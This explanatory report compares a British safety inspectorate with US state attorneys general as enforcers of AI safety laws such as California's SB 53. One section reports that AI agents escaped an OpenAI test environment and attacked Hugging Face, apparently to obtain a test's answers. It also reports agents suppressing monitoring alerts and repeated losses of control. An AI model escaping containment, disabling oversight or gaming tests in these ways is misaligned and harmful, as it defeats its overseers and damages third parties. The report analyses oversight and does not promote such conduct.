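# Safety inspectorates and attorneys general as enforcers of AI safety duties

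## The two enforcers and the duties at issue

Enforcing an AI safety law means checking whether the companies that build the most capable AI systems obey it, and making them comply when they do not. Legislatures can give this work to a safety inspectorate or an attorney general, both long-established kinds of public body. A safety inspectorate employs technically trained inspectors who examine hazardous activities and can order changes themselves. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which is just over fifty years old, does this for factories, building sites, chemical works and offshore platforms. An attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state and can sue companies on the public's behalf. California's attorney general enforces the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

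No safety inspectorate for AI developers has yet built a track record. Officials and researchers have learned about inspectorates from industries where the hazards are mostly physical and engineers have studied them for generations. Whether each lesson applies to AI has to be argued separately.

### The Health and Safety Executive

HSE is a national public body with its own board. The Department for Work and Pensions sponsors it, according to HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025), and the cabinet minister who heads that department appoints board members. In 2026 the minister appointed a deputy chief executive from local government to a vacant seat, as HSE's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions confirms new non-executive director* records. The inspectors are career civil servants, and nobody in the organisation is elected.

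In the year to March 2025 HSE had 2,986 full-time-equivalent staff and spent £310 million, partly offset by £126 million of its own income. The headcount overstates the number of inspectors because it includes scientists, lawyers and policy officials. At the time it also included a new building safety regulator, which the government has since decided to move to another agency. In *Health and Safety Executive*, a written answer to Parliament, the work and pensions minister Stephen Timms (2025) reported 899 full-time-equivalent inspectors on 31 October 2025, including trainees, managers and specialists. Of these, 666 were in the grades that carry out the operational division's work plan.

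An inspector can act before a case reaches court. Besides entering a workplace, the inspector can issue an improvement notice, which is a written order to remedy a breach of law by a set date, or a prohibition notice, which is a written order to stop an activity that risks serious personal injury. HSE's annual report gives about 3,200 improvement notices and 1,200 prohibition notices for 2024/25, against 246 completed prosecutions, 96% of which ended in conviction. Courts convict and impose the fines, but inspectors' orders are a much more common form of compulsion, with roughly eighteen for every completed prosecution.

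### The attorney general

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 of the 50 states. In the other seven, the governor, the legislature or, in Tennessee, the state supreme court appoints one. California elects its attorney general every four years, in the same election as the governor, and neither can dismiss the other.

California's attorney general heads the state's Department of Justice, which has several thousand staff. Its lawyers argue criminal appeals, defend state agencies in court, and bring consumer, antitrust and environmental cases. Other employees include investigators and forensic scientists. The office also handles AI, but SB 53 does not provide for engineers or AI specialists there. The attorney general can hire outside experts for individual cases, as litigators routinely do.

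Without going to court, an attorney general can open an investigation, send a company an investigative subpoena (a written demand for documents or testimony), warn the public, and negotiate a settlement. If the company ignores the subpoena, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce it. Even with good evidence, an attorney general cannot require a developer to withdraw a model or repair a safeguard without a court order or the developer's agreement. An HSE inspector who finds an unguarded machine needs neither and can stop it the same day.

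### Safety "so far as is reasonably practicable"

HSE's inspectors enforce many detailed regulations, but two broad sections of the UK Parliament's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* underlie their work. Section 2 requires employers to protect their workers' health, safety and welfare at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty includes safe plant and systems of work, safe handling of substances, and training and supervision. Section 3 requires employers to conduct their business so that people who do not work for them are not exposed to risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable.

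Both sections impose what lawyers call a general duty, which sets the outcome and leaves the employer to choose the means, rather than prescribing a machine guard, a test or a maximum dose. The duties therefore cover hazards that nobody in Parliament had in mind in 1974. Section 3 is the closer model for a law on AI, because most of the people a dangerous AI system might hurt will never have worked for its developer.

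Both sections depend on the meaning of "reasonably practicable", which English judges settled in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner's death. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an older guide for the organisation's own staff, quotes the ruling. (ALARP is short for "as low as reasonably practicable".) The employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may leave a precaution out only after showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. This test favours safety because the burden of proof is on the employer, who must take a precaution even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk. In the guide's examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not.

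An invented example shows the arithmetic in between. Suppose that an explosion at a plant would kill ten workers and that the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 each year. A new valve would halve that chance for the plant's remaining 20 years. The expected number of deaths prevented is

10 × (1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × 20 = 0.1

If analysts value preventing one death at £2 million, an illustrative round figure, the valve's benefit is £200,000. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the employer would reject a valve that costs £500,000, but under the British test the employer may have to install it. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry association's draft summary of HSE's view, states that an employer may decline a precaution only if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". With a factor of 3, the employer must install the valve if it costs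 £600,000 or less. If it costs £800,000, the ratio is 4 and the employer may decline.

In its guide to cost-benefit analysis, HSE traces the factor of 3 to its submission to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE's nuclear inspectors took from that submission a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. These are rules of thumb. HSE has written no formula for "gross" disproportion, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider when judging it. HSE also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for leaving a risk alone.

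In most cases, inspectors compare what the employer has done with recognised good practice, and nobody calculates costs and benefits. Recognised good practice means standards that HSE, after discussion with employers, unions, trade associations and others, has judged to satisfy the law. An employer who prefers another method must show that it controls the risk at least as well. HSE's staff guide calls for reasoning from first principles, and sometimes for formal cost-benefit analysis, when a situation is complex or a technology is too new to have its own good practice.

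Frontier AI mostly falls into that harder category. The large developers generally publish safety frameworks, but there is much less agreement on how good the tests and safeguards in them must be. The calculation would also be less reliable. An engineer can estimate the valve example's figure of 1 in 1,000 a year from the failure records of similar chemical plant equipment, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping control or helping to build weapons.

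HSE (2025) announced that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 with minor updates in 2003. It said it did not intend to change the principles in its related framework for deciding which risks are tolerable. The statutory wording and the 1949 ruling do not depend on the review, but the staff guide and rules of thumb above are part of the older material and may change.

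### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest obligations fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

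A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the company will treat a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it will then apply, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

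Other duties apply alongside the framework. A developer must publish a transparency report on each new model by the time it releases the model, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

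The enforcement clause, codified as the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, is two sentences long. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty in four situations:

- it fails to publish or transmit a required document in compliant form;
- it makes a false or misleading statement that the statute prohibits;
- it fails to report a critical safety incident as required;
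- it fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general may sue for it, so members of the public who suffer harm cannot. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports but cannot fine anybody. Employees who face retaliation for reporting dangers can bring their own cases under a separate part of SB 53. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

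Legislators cut the penalty cap from $10 million to $1 million in the bill's final weeks, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The total penalty would depend largely on how a court counted violations, since the statute does not settle whether, for example, a month of ignoring one promise in a framework is one violation or thirty.

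New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers the same class of large developers and requires the same framework and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state's attorney general can sue over the same four kinds of failure, for up to $1 million on a first violation and $3 million on later ones, but New York is also creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

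### A promise to keep, or a standard of care

SB 53 requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, and then to do what it wrote. None of the act's duties requires the developer to take due care. That phrase appears only in the legislature's opening findings, which state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The committee's analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and noted that it sets no specific standards for what developers disclose.

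That predecessor was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It too required a written safety protocol, but it also imposed a duty that did not depend on what the company wrote. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure, and they could not have released a model that posed such a risk. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction or damages as well as penalties. For a violation that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train,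 the bill's minimum, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Like the British duty, it sets an outcome and leaves the means open, but it is less demanding because it does not require precautions up to the point where their cost becomes grossly disproportionate. The burden of proof also differs. A British employer has to show that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable, whereas California's attorney general, as plaintiff, would have had to prove that the developer was careless.

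An invented case shows how the two Californian texts differ. A developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model, before release, for its ability to help make biological weapons. The company releases a model in March, and the laboratory tests it in April. To bring a case under SB 53, the attorney general needs the published framework and the two dates, which any competent lawyer can present to a judge. If the laboratory had instead tested the model before release, but for only two days and with methods that a determined attacker would easily outdo, the company would have kept its promise, and the attorney general would probably have no case under SB 53. A case would still be possible under SB 1047, but the enforcer would have to form a view on how long competent testing takes, what a better test would have cost and might have found, what other developers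 were doing at the time, and whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. Specialists disagree about all of these questions, and the enforcer might have to answer them before anyone had come to harm.

SB 1047 listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, all "relevant but not conclusive". These were the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed its risks. Only the second resembles the work that SB 53 gives the attorney general. The others call for technical evaluation. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have set up a technical division to advise the attorney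 general on possible violations.

The contrast is one of degree. If a framework commits a company to "appropriate" safeguards, someone in an SB 53 case must still make a technical judgment about what was appropriate. SB 1047 would have been easier to enforce on this point because, unlike SB 53, it required protocols detailed and objective enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them.

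A duty to keep promises also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a developer with a vague framework has less to breach than a rival with an exacting one. Publication creates pressure against vagueness, since journalists, customers and competitors can all read the framework, but that pressure is not a legal penalty. In Britain, section 2 of the 1974 Act requires employers to prepare a written safety policy, but the general duty binds them whatever the policy contains. Under HSE's staff guide, a company may retreat from a standard stricter than the law requires, provided that it still meets the legal one. Under SB 53, the attorney general enforces the company's own standard, which the company can lower by publishing a revision and a justification.

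Under the narrower duty, developers can tell in advance what would put them in breach, and a court can decide most cases without settling a scientific dispute. The drawback is that a developer can keep every promise and still run a risk that most experts would consider reckless.

Five criteria determine which enforcer suits which duty. The first is whether the enforcer can find out what happened inside the company, including what the company would prefer not to disclose. The second is whether it has the technical judgment to tell a weak safeguard from an adequate one. The third is whether it can act quickly enough to matter, since a new model may reach millions of people within days and a lawsuit can take years. The fourth is whether it will treat similar developers consistently, whichever inspector or lawyer handles the file. The fifth is whether it can stay independent, given that inspectors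 deal with the same companies year after year and most attorneys general have to win elections. Technical judgment matters least when the duty is to follow a clearly written framework, so under SB 53 an inspectorate's advantage, if it has one, would lie mainly in information and speed. The closer a law comes to requiring reasonable care, the more the choice depends on which enforcer has the technical judgment to assess it.

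## Inspection powers and investigative subpoenas

HSE inspectors and attorneys general can both compel a company to provide information without first showing that it broke the law. An inspector goes to the site and chooses what to examine, and refusing the inspector is a crime. A company that receives an attorney general's subpoena gathers the evidence itself, and in California it faces no penalty for refusing until a judge has ordered it to comply.

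### What an inspector can demand

Section 20 of the 1974 Act, in the UK Parliament's amended text, lets inspectors enter any premises they have reason to believe they need to enter to enforce safety law. They must come at a reasonable time, or at any time if they think the situation may be dangerous. They do not need a judge's approval. The "warrant" an inspector carries is HSE's document appointing them, and HSE (2022) lists the powers it confers. Inspectors may bring specialists and equipment, and a police officer if they have reason to expect serious obstruction.

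Once inside, an inspector can take measurements, photographs and recordings, and collect samples of materials or of the air. HSE's instructions to inspectors, *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers*, tell them to divide each sample into three parts, for the laboratory, the inspector and the occupier. The occupier can then commission a separate analysis. The inspector can dismantle, test or take away any object that appears to have caused danger or to be likely to cause it. The inspector can also order the company to leave a room or a machine undisturbed for as long as is reasonably necessary for the investigation.

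The company must produce the records that safety law requires it to keep, and any other document the inspector needs to see. Anyone likely to have relevant information must answer the inspector's questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. That person may choose one companion, and the inspector decides who else may attend, so the employer has no right to sit in. Inspectors do not have to arrange interviews through the employer, and HSE's *Witness statements* suggests contacting some witnesses at home.

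An inspector can use most inspection powers without suspecting a breach, because the test is whether the step is necessary for enforcing the law. The inspector can dismantle or remove an object only if there appears to be a danger, but still doesn't need evidence that anyone broke a rule.

Inspectors have no general power to search. Under HSE's instructions, a search is a rare step that needs the occupier's written consent. Any use of their powers must be necessary, justified and proportionate. If an inspector oversteps, a court may exclude the evidence and the company may sue for damages.

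Inspectors also cannot compel a company to hand over documents covered by legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients and papers prepared for litigation. If a company expects to be prosecuted over an accident, it may ask an engineer for a report to help its lawyers decide whether to fight the case, and it can keep that report from HSE. If it commissioned the report simply because an accident had happened, or to prevent another, it cannot withhold it. Because some reports are privileged, HSE warns inspectors not to rely on the employer's report about a piece of equipment.

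Disobeying an inspector's requirement carries a maximum penalty of two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. Compass Chambers, a group of Scottish advocates, lists three related offences: an employee refusing to answer, an employee answering untruthfully, and an adviser telling an employee not to answer.

### How a subpoena works

California lets the head of each state department, including the attorney general, investigate matters under their department's jurisdiction. According to Justia's *2007 California Government Code Article 2. Investigations And Hearings* (2007), the attorney general can demand documents and "tangible things", summon witnesses to testify, and send written questions (interrogatories).

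The threshold for using this power is as low as HSE's. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that the attorney general needs neither a charge nor a pending hearing. It likened the power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. The subject must fall within the attorney general's authority, the demand must be reasonably definite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. *Business and Professions Code section 16759* (Public.Law) sets a higher threshold for city attorneys and county counsel, who must reasonably believe that there may have been a violation.

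Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows the attorney general to sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, and to issue subpoenas while preparing such a case. New York courts require some factual basis for the inquiry, but the standard is low. A company can ask a judge to quash the subpoena.

A Californian company can object to a subpoena without going to court by stating its objection and withholding the material. The attorney general must then petition a judge to compel the company to hand it over. The judge orders the company to explain its refusal and, if the state issued the subpoena properly, orders it to comply. The company risks punishment for contempt of court only if it disobeys this second order, under *Government Code section 11188*, as published by Public.Law.

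*Brovelli* shows that courts can enforce an investigative subpoena quickly, but that faulty service can undo their orders. A deputy attorney general issued a subpoena to Rocklite, a block manufacturer, on 14 December 1960. Rocklite ignored it, and by 4 January a judge had ordered the company to produce its documents. When it still refused, the trial court fined it $500 and ordered four officers jailed until it complied. In August 1961, the California Supreme Court annulled the contempt judgment because the state had served its papers on a sales manager and an office manager without the legally required notice, which left the state with no valid order eight months after the subpoena.

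Some companies can now also challenge a state subpoena in federal court before any court enforces it. The law firm Jenner & Block reports that on 29 April 2026 the US Supreme Court let a religious nonprofit do this with a New Jersey subpoena for information about its donors. The court reasoned that the demand itself would deter donors and so burdened the nonprofit's freedom of association. An AI developer asked for its security logs would struggle to show a similar injury, unless it could argue that the attorney general was retaliating against it for its speech.

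Attorneys general and inspectors also reach witnesses differently. When an attorney general summons a company to testify, the company designates the people "most qualified" to speak on the listed subjects. The attorney general can instead summon a particular engineer, but has to know whom to ask for. An inspector on the premises can question whoever was on shift.

### The subpoena to OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative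 Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena the next day.

The subpoena sought more information about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models, according to IT之家's *加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险* (2026), a Chinese outlet's summary of a Reuters report. It therefore covered more than the Hugging Face attack. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quotes a statement in which Bonta asserted that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, even during testing. His office wanted to determine whether OpenAI had failed to meet that responsibility. Fifteen other attorneys general, led by Iowa's, also asked the company for information about the attack.

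Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state had by then received "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and "continues to stonewall". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which takes that figure from the complaint.

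OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep sharing information. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and objected that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem every major lab had identified. In the quoted remarks, Pusateri does not address what OpenAI produced, what it redacted or why.

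These are an allegation and a reply, not a finding that OpenAI broke the law on subpoenas. Recipients of large demands often negotiate their scope and produce documents in stages, so a thin response after 47 days could be an early instalment or a refusal. If the state's description is accurate, though, its lawyers had learned little from the documents that wasn't already on OpenAI's website. The court may never decide whether OpenAI's response was lawful, because the state sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not the subpoena statute.

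The incident counts also show a weakness of written demands. Duball reports that OpenAI had sent notices about misbehaving models to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. That figure can fit with 80 losses of control and 27 public disclosures, since one loss of control might affect several organisations or none. But an attorney general who has only the totals cannot tell what the company counted as an incident or what it left out.

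### Inspecting an AI developer

How section 20 would work at an AI developer can only be inferred from its use in industry. Entering the building would achieve less than it does in a factory, where an inspector can notice an unguarded machine by walking past it. A developer's offices contain mostly desks, and its models may run in data centres in another state. An inspector would need an account on the company's internal systems, with permission to read records and run tests.

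Logs are, in principle, the easiest evidence to obtain. The state alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. A subpoena can reach records of network traffic and security alerts, which could show when the agents got out, which alarms went off and whether anyone read them. But these records may be incomplete, because the company selects the extracts and even an honest company's logs may have gaps. According to Boone's summary of the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had managed to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An inspector with direct access could compare the monitoring logs with records that the agents did not control, such as a cloud provider's bills.

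The nearest equivalent of leaving a scene undisturbed would be an order to preserve the logs, the test environment's settings and the exact version of the model involved. Developers routinely change all three. A lawyer can also demand preservation, but an inspector could check the same day whether the company had complied.

Documents about a training run can show how much computing power the developer used, what behaviour it rewarded and who approved each stage. That is enough to establish whether the developer skipped a risk assessment promised in its frontier AI framework, but documents reveal much less about what the model learned to do. Evaluation reports record the score, the date, the number of attempts and the tools the model had, and a specialist can often recognise a weak test from these details. But somebody has to run a stronger test on the model to find out whether the weak one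 missed a dangerous ability.

Access therefore matters most for unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models of this kind. Section 20 allows inspectors to test "articles" and "substances", terms that fit physical objects such as pressure valves better than a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Inspectors might rely on a final clause granting "any other power which is necessary", which HSE already cites as a possible basis for copying a computer's hard drive in exceptional cases. It is similarly doubtful whether California's term "tangible things" covers weights. A legislature that wants an enforcer to test models should explicitly grant that power in the statute.

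Staff interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as a warning given in a meeting or a test cut short to meet a deadline. Both enforcers can compel testimony, which can help the witness as well as the state. Duball recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact with outside auditors reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. An employee who answers a legal demand has a stronger defence against such a charge than one who volunteers the same facts.

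A complete answer to a subpoena would often be enough to enforce SB 53, but enforcing a reasonable-care duty would more often require testing the model.

### Objections to standing access

Trade secrets are likely to be developers' first worry about inspectors with permanent access. Section 28 of the 1974 Act restricts what inspectors may disclose and mentions trade secrets by name. In California, an investigator who improperly reveals a company's private information commits a misdemeanour and can no longer act for the department, according to Justia. Investigators may still use the material in court or share it with other agencies that agree to keep it confidential. These rules deter leaks but protect less well when an inspector later joins a competitor. An inspector could remember a valuable training method and describe it in a sentence, whereas a rival needs a plant to exploit a secret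 chemical process.

The security of model weights is a more serious objection, because a thief who copies them has the whole model, and each additional account gives an attacker another way in. HSE's practice with computers suggests a partial answer. Its inspectors normally ask the company to print what they need, and consider copying a drive only in exceptional cases. At an AI developer, inspectors could work on the company's own machines, under its security controls, and take away test results but not the weights. This would reduce the risk of theft but not eliminate it.

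Testing can itself be dangerous. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face's investigation indicated the agents had attacked the company to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. An inspector who repeated that test in a badly isolated environment could cause another attack. Section 20 already requires inspectors to ask suitable people about the dangers before dismantling or testing anything, and to let a responsible person from the site watch on request.

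Self-incrimination is a weaker objection for companies than for their staff. In Britain, prosecutors cannot use a compelled answer against the person who gave it, or against that person's spouse or civil partner, but they may be able to use a director's answer against the company. This protection does not cover documents that already existed. HSE tells inspectors to offer anyone they suspect of an offence an interview under caution, in which the suspect may stay silent, rather than compel a statement. In California, companies have no privilege against self-incrimination over their records under *Brovelli*. Individual engineers do have the privilege, so an American inspectorate could not compel them to give incriminating answers, as British inspectors can under section 20, without granting them immunity.

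The US Constitution would also limit surprise visits. The US Supreme Court held in 1978 that federal workplace inspectors need a judge's warrant when an employer refuses them entry. They can get one without evidence of a breach if the inspection follows a neutral schedule. A Californian inspectorate would probably face the same rule and be slower than HSE, but it could still make routine visits to developers it did not suspect of a breach.

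## Who judges whether precautions were adequate

An HSE inspector, with advice from colleagues, decides whether the precautions described in a developer's test reports and logs were adequate. A tribunal or court reviews that decision only if the case gets that far. An attorney general's lawyers can only argue that the precautions were inadequate, and a judge, or in some cases a jury, decides after hearing experts hired by each side.

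### How an inspector decides

Inspectors usually judge precautions against recognised good practice, meaning the standards that HSE accepts as satisfying the law. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) explains to its staff how to do this. Much good practice is written down in HSE guidance, British and international technical standards, and trade associations' manuals. The most authoritative documents are Approved Codes of Practice, which HSE issues with a minister's consent. Under section 17 of the 1974 Act, if a company on trial did not follow a relevant code, the court must treat that point as proved against it unless the company shows that it met the law in another way. An inspector therefore seldom has to work out how strong a walkway should be, because a published standard already specifies it.

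When a case goes beyond an inspector's knowledge, HSE can send specialists in fields such as structural, electrical or process engineering. It also has a laboratory in Buxton, Derbyshire, whose scientists examine failed equipment. Timms's total for inspectors does not show how many are specialists.

HSE is short of experienced staff. British Safety Council's *HSE tells MPs it has been under considerable financial pressure* reports that HSE's chief executive, Sarah Albon, told MPs the organisation was still recovering from a hiring freeze a decade earlier. Training new recruits had taken experienced inspectors away from other work, and Albon was dissatisfied with the proportion of really experienced staff. This shortage probably hurts HSE most in cases that resemble frontier AI, because a recent recruit can compare a machine guard with a standard but needs longer to learn how to judge an unfamiliar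 process.

In January 2026, HSE assured its board that its combination of policy, science and regulation enables inspectors to assess how companies manage risks, including where they use AI (HSE, 2026). This assurance concerned employers who use AI in their workplaces, so it is not evidence that HSE could tell whether a test of an AI model's ability to help with biological weapons is rigorous.

For the most dangerous installations, the operator must also present a safety case, a written argument that the whole site is safe. Britain imposed this requirement on offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident and shows how it controls each hazard. Specialists look for hazards the operator missed and for safeguards it claims are more effective than the evidence shows. The platform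 may not operate until the regulator accepts the safety case. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can release a model without any official accepting its frontier AI framework.

### The Chevron case

Specialists can be wrong even about familiar hazards, as the UK Supreme Court case *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018) shows. In April 2013 an HSE inspector and three colleagues with relevant specialist expertise visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea. They examined the stairways and steel gratings leading to the helideck, the installation's main access point. One of them struck a panel with a firefighting axe to test how far it had corroded. The inspector concluded that people could fall through the metal and served a prohibition notice.

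Chevron appealed to an employment tribunal, which hears challenges to HSE's notices, and removed the metalwork for testing in July. The expert's report, dated March 2014, found that everything passed the British Standard strength test except the panel that the axe had damaged, which might well have passed otherwise.

The tribunal said it would have upheld the notice, with some changes, if it had considered only the information that the inspector had or should have had in April 2013. After taking the laboratory results into account, it found that there had been no risk of serious injury and cancelled the notice. HSE's inspector argued that the tribunal should have ignored evidence that could not have existed at the time. The English Court of Appeal had taken that view in another case in 2015.

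The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Black reasoned that the company's appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion. The tribunal must therefore decide for itself whether the danger existed on the day, giving due regard to the inspector's expertise but using any evidence that helps. An inspector cannot withdraw a prohibition notice that took effect immediately, so if tribunals could not consider later evidence, a company might have to make repairs that everyone knew were unnecessary.

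Lady Black added that cancelling a notice on new evidence does not imply criticism of the inspector, who often has to act urgently on incomplete information. The company must obey the notice until a tribunal suspends or cancels it, which protects the public in the meantime. Inspectors might feel freer to act, knowing that a tribunal can correct a mistake.

This arrangement allows for expert error because the inspector acts first and the tribunal checks the decision afterwards. In Chevron's case the check was slow. The company's test report came eleven months after the inspection, and the final ruling came nearly five years after the inspection. Gunnyeon (2018) writes in *HSE appeals* that notices had been hard to overturn before that ruling, even where a company could show that there had been no risk, so earlier mistakes may have gone uncorrected. A single case cannot show how often inspectors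 are wrong.

Appeals also correct inspectors only when they wrongly find fault. A company has good reason to challenge a notice about a safe walkway, but it will not appeal when an inspector mistakenly passes a dangerous one.

An AI inspectorate could correct its errors more easily in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for an expert to test months later. But Chevron's expert had an agreed test with a pass mark, and no such test exists for most dangerous abilities of AI models. A grating that bears the required load is strong enough, whereas a model that gives no useful help with a weapon during a test may still give it to someone who phrases the request better. Later testing could therefore confirm an inspector's fears about a model more easily than dispel them.

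### How a court decides

In an attorney general's case, lawyers first have to turn a technical failing into a legal claim. California's suit against OpenAI depends partly on an engineering question, whether the company's isolated test environment and monitoring were fit for models with advanced hacking abilities. The California Attorney General alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, as Boone reports, and that the company broke its own policies. A court can judge deception largely by comparing what the company said with what it knew, but to judge foreseeability it must decide what a competent developer would have expected in July 2026.

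Each side hires experts, and the other side's lawyers question them before and during the trial. California judges must exclude speculative expert opinion, and they can appoint an expert of their own. The parties choose experts whose opinions help them, which can leave a judge with two confident but incompatible accounts. But opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to find weak points in an expert's reasoning, and nobody has that job when an inspector consults colleagues.

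California's supreme court held in 2020 that a judge, without a jury, decides government suits for penalties and injunctions under the state's unfair competition law. It is less clear whether a developer could demand a jury under SB 53, whose enforcement clause provides only for penalties.

### Who has to prove it

When experts disagree, the outcome can depend on which side bears the burden of proof. In a British prosecution under the general duties, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company exposed people to a real risk, not a trivial or fanciful one. The prosecutor does not have to identify the precaution the company should have taken. Section 40 of the 1974 Act then requires the company to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, but only on the balance of probabilities.

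The Court of Appeal upheld section 40 in 2002 against a claim that it violated the presumption of innocence. The court reasoned in part that the company knows its own operations and can produce the evidence more easily than the prosecutor. That reasoning applies at least as well to AI, since a developer may be the only organisation that has run an unreleased model.

Section 40 covers only criminal cases, and appeals against notices are civil. HSE's *Drafting notices* nevertheless advises inspectors that proving a risk should be enough to uphold a notice under a "reasonably practicable" duty, even if it is hard to say which steps the company failed to take.

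In a California civil suit, the attorney general generally has to prove that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. Suppose a developer ran one monitoring system on its test agents, and equally convincing experts disagree about whether a second was worth its cost. A British court would convict if the prosecutor had already proved a real risk, whereas the attorney general would lose under a reasonable-care law such as SB 1047.

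This British advantage comes from the statute and does not require an inspectorate. A legislature could write a similar rule into a civil law that an attorney general enforces, and the developer would then have to justify leaving out the second system.

### What attorneys general know about AI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has begun to hire technical staff. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported in November that he planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Three months later, he told Reuters that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). Neither account gives a headcount or a budget. Much of the interview concerned chatbots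 that harm young people and sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot. The new staff will probably have to divide their time between such cases and catastrophic risk.

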